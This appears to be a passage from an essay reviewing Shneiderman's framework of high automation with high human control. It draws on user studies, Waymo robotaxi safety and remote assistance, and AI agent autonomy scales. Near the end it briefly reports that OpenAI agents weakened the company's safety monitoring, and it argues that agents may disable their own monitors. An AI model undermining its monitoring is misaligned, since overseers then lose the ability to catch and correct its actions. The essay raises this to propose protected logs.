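A study of medication support comes closer to testing Shneiderman's claim, because one of its designs added automation while still letting users correct the system. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) describes a prototype that recognized medicines and logged each dose. In one version, users confirmed each record before the system saved it. In another, the system saved the record automatically and offered an undo button. In the fully automatic version, the system also started the recognition, and users had no routine way to undo the record.

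You and Zhou recruited 53 people, of whom 32 tried all three versions, in varying orders. They tested each version with a dose taken on time, a late dose and a wrong medicine, using placebos or empty containers. The ratings below run from 1 to 5. Those for control and trust come from the 27 people who answered every question on those scales.

| Measure | Confirm first | Automatic with undo | Fully automatic |
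|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and control | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Trust and reliance | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Overall satisfaction | 4.06 | 4.31 | 3.22 |
| Interruption (higher is worse) | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |
| People who ranked it first | 12 | 17 | 3 |

People's sense of control showed no statistically significant difference between confirming records and being able to undo automatic logging. It dropped with full automation, but that version both added automation and removed the undo button. A fully automatic version with an undo button would have helped show which change people disliked. The results are also mostly opinions. You and Zhou did not test whether people caught more false records with one version than with another, which is what matters for safety.

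Five of the 11 older adults interviewed preferred full automation. Some people had poor memory, weak eyesight or shaky hands, so each confirmation was a chore and the right to confirm everything was worth little to them. Several of the five still wanted to confirm unusual cases, such as a possible wrong medicine or a change of prescription.

Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, gave 20 people tasks in Google Sheets and in Figma, a design program, with two AI assistants. The fully automated assistant tried to do the whole task from a typed request. The guided assistant automated repetitive steps when the user asked, and gave illustrated instructions for the rest. On average, people completed 88.5% of the spreadsheet tasks with the guided assistant and 35% with the fully automated one. They completed 55% and 20% of the design tasks, respectively. In Sheets,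 18 of the 20 people felt more in control with the guided assistant, and in Figma 16 did.

This is weaker support for keeping people in control than it seems, because Khurana and colleagues built the automated assistant to make occasional mistakes, as they believed commercial ones did. It tended to fail on requests with several parts, and they had chosen tasks that needed several stages of help. They also did not test the instructions separately from the partial automation. The comparison does show how unreliable automation takes control away. People made 192 trial-and-error attempts with the automated assistant, mostly to undo or repair its work, against 89 with the guided one. It does not show how they would have fared with full automation that usually worked. Even with the mistakes, six of the 20 participants preferred full automation.

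### Feeling in control and being in control

A deeper problem with ratings of control is that people can feel less in control without losing any power that matters. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, had 43 students inflate balloons on a screen. Each pump earned money, but a burst balloon earned nothing. In every condition, the computer did the pumping and the students could stop it with the space bar. The conditions differed only in how the pumping started.

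When students could start with any key at any time, they rated their control at 5.1 out of 7. The rating fell to 4.6 when the computer chose the key, to 4.1 when it also chose the moment, and to 3.8 when it started by itself. The choice of key did not affect the balloon, and students had the same power to stop throughout.

Automation raised the sense of control in another of their experiments. The computer sometimes warned 51 students when a balloon was about halfway to bursting. They felt slightly more in control when the warning came in 80% of trials (3.9) than when it came in 20% (3.5). They also pumped the surviving balloons further and did not burst significantly more balloons. Here the students probably gained some real control as well, because a warning makes the stop key more useful.

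*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared drivers' ratings with their behavior in a simulator. Twenty-four drivers overtook slower traffic in a car that maintained its speed automatically and helped to steer. In every automated trial, the car steered toward a motorcycle without warning. In one mode, the driver and the computer turned the wheel together. In the other, control passed to the driver when the driver pushed hard enough, and returned to the computer afterwards.

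Drivers who shared the wheel reacted sooner, stayed further from a collision, and rated their control higher. The computer aimed for a prerecorded path in both modes, so this is modest evidence that designers can improve human control without removing automation. But after George and colleagues adjusted for the mode, later reactions were associated with higher ratings of control, the reverse of what they had expected. The data supported one of the 15 links they had predicted between drivers' behavior and their ratings of the experience: drivers felt less understood by the car when they had to fight it for the wheel. They treat the findings as preliminary because the sample was small and came from a single university.

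Shneiderman's chart would benefit from a definition of human control that requires people to have both the authority to change what a system does and the ability to do so. An override button gives them the authority, but their ability depends on noticing the problem in time and knowing what to do about it.

### Skills and vigilance

Automation can also erode the skills people may need when it fails, and people find it hard to stay vigilant when they have less to do. Shneiderman acknowledges both problems near the end of his paper, where he lists them as difficult questions and offers no solution. They are especially serious for systems that combine high automation with an override, since a person who has not used the override for two years may be worse at the job than someone who does it by hand every day. None of the user studies could detect this loss of skill, because each lasted a single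 session.

Shneiderman is right that automation and human control are not opposites by definition. Designers can add automation without measurably reducing people's sense of control, at least where people have time to notice a mistake and a way to reverse it. Nobody has shown how often this is possible. The claim that combining high automation with high human control makes people perform better and more safely is still a hypothesis. It is least certain for life-critical systems, where a person may have only seconds to take over a task they no longer practice.

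## How has the framework fared with driverless cars and AI agents?

On a version of his chart, Shneiderman placed the car of 1980 at modest automation and high human control, and the self-driving cars of 2020 at high automation but "inadequate human control". His goal for 2040 is a reliable, safe and trustworthy self-driving car with high automation and high human control.

Shneiderman expected carmakers to reach the 2040 car gradually, by refining features such as collision avoidance until drivers had less to do. Regional centers, similar to air traffic control, would supervise thousands of cars, track near misses and adjust road speeds for the weather. Much of the human control over the car would therefore belong to people in these centers. As with the pain pump, the chart does not separate their control from the user's.

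Shneiderman also suspected that cars in which passengers could read or sleep would take more than a decade to arrive. They arrived much sooner in some cities. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 it was providing more than half a million trips a week, as Popa reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026).

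### Crash rates against human drivers

Two analyses compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities. Waymo publishes one and updates it regularly. The other, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund.

| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
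| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Other main result | 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes that a person would normally report to the police |

The close match on injuries is reassuring because IIHS sorted the crashes independently. For most of the period, robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, which few human drivers would report. The researchers therefore reviewed 736 crashes from several companies and kept the 22% that a reasonable person would probably have reported. Both analyses still rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. Its competitors do not publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

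Waymo's advantage is greatest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. For crashes that injured pedestrians, the figures are 7 and 93. The gap is smaller for rear-end crashes (88 against 169), but Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include cases in which another driver hit a robotaxi from behind.

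The results vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's analysis also leaves freeways, where its cars had serious problems in 2026, out of its human figures.

### What remote staff do

Robotaxi companies employ people who help the cars from a distance. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information or advice while the car continues to drive, from remote driving, in which the person does some or all of the driving.

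In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies whether they used remote assistance or remote driving. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, allows only remote assistance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla also lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

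In its reply, Waymo wrote that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. The assistants wait for a car's software to send a request instead of watching the cars. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. An answer takes seconds, and the software can reject it. Waymo had also built a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had used it only in training.

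Waymo's assistants see only what the software sends them, so they cannot notice a problem it has missed. Their role is very different from that of the staff in Shneiderman's regional center, who would supervise traffic as a whole.

All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff step in. Waymo argued that the number of requests is not material, since the software resolves the vast majority before anyone answers, and that requests per mile have fallen. That would be a good reason to publish the number of requests that staff answer as well. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can tell how much the cars depend on people, so outsiders can only guess where the product Shneiderman discussed most falls on his vertical axis, human control.

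### A wrong answer and a long queue

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. Its software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an assistant in Michigan, who answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB describes the incident in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

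The assistant had authority over the car's next move but misjudged the situation. The car had already stopped, so human involvement seems to have made it less safe in this case. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant had a US driver's license or had received outdated images. The license seems an unlikely explanation, because the assistants without one work in the Philippines. A better question from the senator's office is why the software, which can refuse unsafe advice, followed this advice.

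The school bus problem also goes beyond one bad answer. Austin's school district has reported multiple incidents, and Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars in December 2025. Eleven months later, federal regulators were investigating whether the recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a different weakness. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic lights by treating them as four-way stops. But the software sometimes requested confirmation first, and so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked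 like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately. A center of the kind Shneiderman proposed might have helped. Waymo eventually controlled the fleet as a whole by pausing the service and sending cars back to their depots in waves.

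Waymo's longer-term remedy was to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively". This addressed the shortage of human attention by reducing the cars' need for it. That may well be the right decision, given how many of the intersections the cars crossed successfully, but it moves the design away from the 2040 goal.

### Do robotaxis refute the framework?

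Crash figures show that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, even though passengers control little beyond the destination and when to stop, and nobody watches the road for them. If Shneiderman meant that cars with so little human control could not be safe, he was wrong about ordinary city streets.

His paper answers this by allowing more computer control as the setting becomes standardized, and less supervision once a design has been shown to work. Waymo's robotaxis partly fit this description, since they drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). On this reading, the cars have simply moved into the part of the chart where automatic transmissions belong.

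San Francisco's streets are much less standardized than an elevator shaft, and it would be circular to call them standardized only because robotaxis do well there. A fairer test is whether Shneiderman predicted where the cars would struggle, and he did so rather well. In 2020 he listed special cases that would need human control, including construction zones and guidance from police officers.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways, and the company stopped its freeway rides everywhere. It had also stopped them in May because of the same kind of mistake, and Popa reported that they had resumed only in late July.

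Later in November, Waymo issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned how the cars handled closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had solved the second problem before it filed the recall, but it had no final fix for the first and was keeping the cars off freeways. It knew of 11 closed-lane incidents since the start of October, none involving a collision or an injury.

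So the standardized reading holds up better, with one large change in who exercises control. Waymo and California dealt with the freeway problem by restricting where the cars could go, which made the setting more standardized again, rather than by giving a passenger or a remote assistant more control over the car. This was strong human control, but it came from a company and a regulator, so it belongs more with the independent oversight in Shneiderman's paper than with his vertical axis.

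Shneiderman also quotes a "law" from the roboticist Robin Murphy that describes the robotaxis of 2026 better than Shneiderman's own chart does. Under this law, any deployment of robots will be less autonomous than intended and leave too few ways to coordinate with the people who must deal with the problems. Robotaxis drive well most of the time, but the arrangements for handling the times they don't have been much less reliable.

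### The single scale returns

Work on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and testing a program, has revived the kind of scale that Shneiderman wanted to replace. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request |
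| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent share the planning and the work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for approval at certain points |
| 5 | Observer | The user watches and can switch the agent off |

The user does less at each step, so this looks like the old trade-off between automation and human control. It also shares the ten-level scale's weakness, because two users at Level 5 may differ greatly in what they let the agent access and whether they can undo its work.

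But Feng and colleagues also treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability, so a very capable agent can be kept at Level 1 or 2. A chart with capability on one axis and the user's role on the other would resemble Shneiderman's, except that capability, like the Mars rovers' self-sufficiency, is not the same as automation. Their scale is more useful than his vertical axis in one respect, because it specifies what a person does at each point.

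Shneiderman has objected to delegation since at least 1997, when he debated Pattie Maes of MIT. He defended interfaces that people operate directly, while Maes argued that software was becoming too complex for people to manage without agents. In 2020 he was still criticizing the assumption that designers have to choose between automation and human control, and singled out a Google design guide for describing an "essential balance between automation and user control".

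### Do people who delegate more also intervene more?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

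Shneiderman would hope to see this combination of more automation and more active steering, but it may be less significant than it seems. Users who have waived step-by-step approval can object only by interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions probably replace refusals they would have made when asked to approve a step. People who keep using an agent for months may also differ from those who give up early. And counting interruptions doesn't show how many mistakes users missed, which matters more for control than how often they press stop.

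### Control in proportion to risk

Researchers who build on the framework have tried to specify when people should decide. Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025) cites Shneiderman's paper as part of the basis for human-centered AI and combines it with "meaningful human control", an idea from debates about autonomous weapons. For Liu and Xu, control requires that people understand the system, can intervene effectively, and can be held responsible for the outcome. This standard is stricter than having a stop button, and it partly supplies the definition of control that Shneiderman did not give.

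They also say that an AI system's autonomy should depend on the risk. It may make decisions by itself in low-risk tasks such as data entry. In moderate-risk tasks such as content moderation, it may propose decisions under human supervision. In high-risk uses such as surgical robots and autonomous weapons, it should only support a person who makes the final decision.

The rule is easy to apply, but it brings back a single scale, on which automation falls as risk rises. It also conflicts with Shneiderman's own exceptions, such as the pacemaker, a very high-risk device whose wearer cannot approve each heartbeat. Driving is also high-risk, and reducing robotaxis to driver assistance might lead to more deaths on the streets where they now outperform human drivers.

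Liu and Xu also require that a person's decision take effect, and they think an algorithm that overrules it undermines human control. Waymo, however, treats its software's ability to reject human advice as a safety feature. The school bus incident makes it hard to agree entirely with Liu and Xu, since the children would have been safer if the software had overruled the assistant.

### When the agent is faster than the person

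Liu and Xu's rule assumes that a person has time to decide, but they also write that autonomous systems act faster than people can react, which makes direct supervision impossible. For AI agents, this is the most serious problem with aiming for both high automation and high human control. An agent can change hundreds of files while its user reads the first one. If it requests approval for every change, the user will either become the bottleneck, as Waymo's staff did during the power cut, or start approving changes without reading them.

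Users keep some control at that speed. They can limit in advance what an agent may touch or spend, have it work on copies, and require approval only for steps they cannot reverse, such as sending money or deleting the last backup. The interlocks, reversible actions and audit trails in Shneiderman's paper support all of these measures. But limits stop only the mistakes that someone has anticipated, and users can undo the rest only if they discover them in time. For long tasks, users will often depend on other software to find those mistakes.

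An agent may also interfere with the checks on it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. The framework does not account for this, because treating automation and human control as separate axes assumes that a system's automation leaves human control where the designers put it. Unlike an elevator, which cannot disconnect its own alarm, an agent with broad permissions may be able to disable its own monitoring. In that case more automation does reduce human control, even if the designers intended both to be high.

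Shneiderman's comparison with flight recorders suggests a partial remedy. A recorder is useful to crash investigators because pilots cannot rewrite it afterwards. Agents' logs and monitors need the same protection, so they should run on systems that the agent has no permission to change, supervised by people who did not assign the task. The remedy is partial because someone still has to read the record before the damage becomes permanent.
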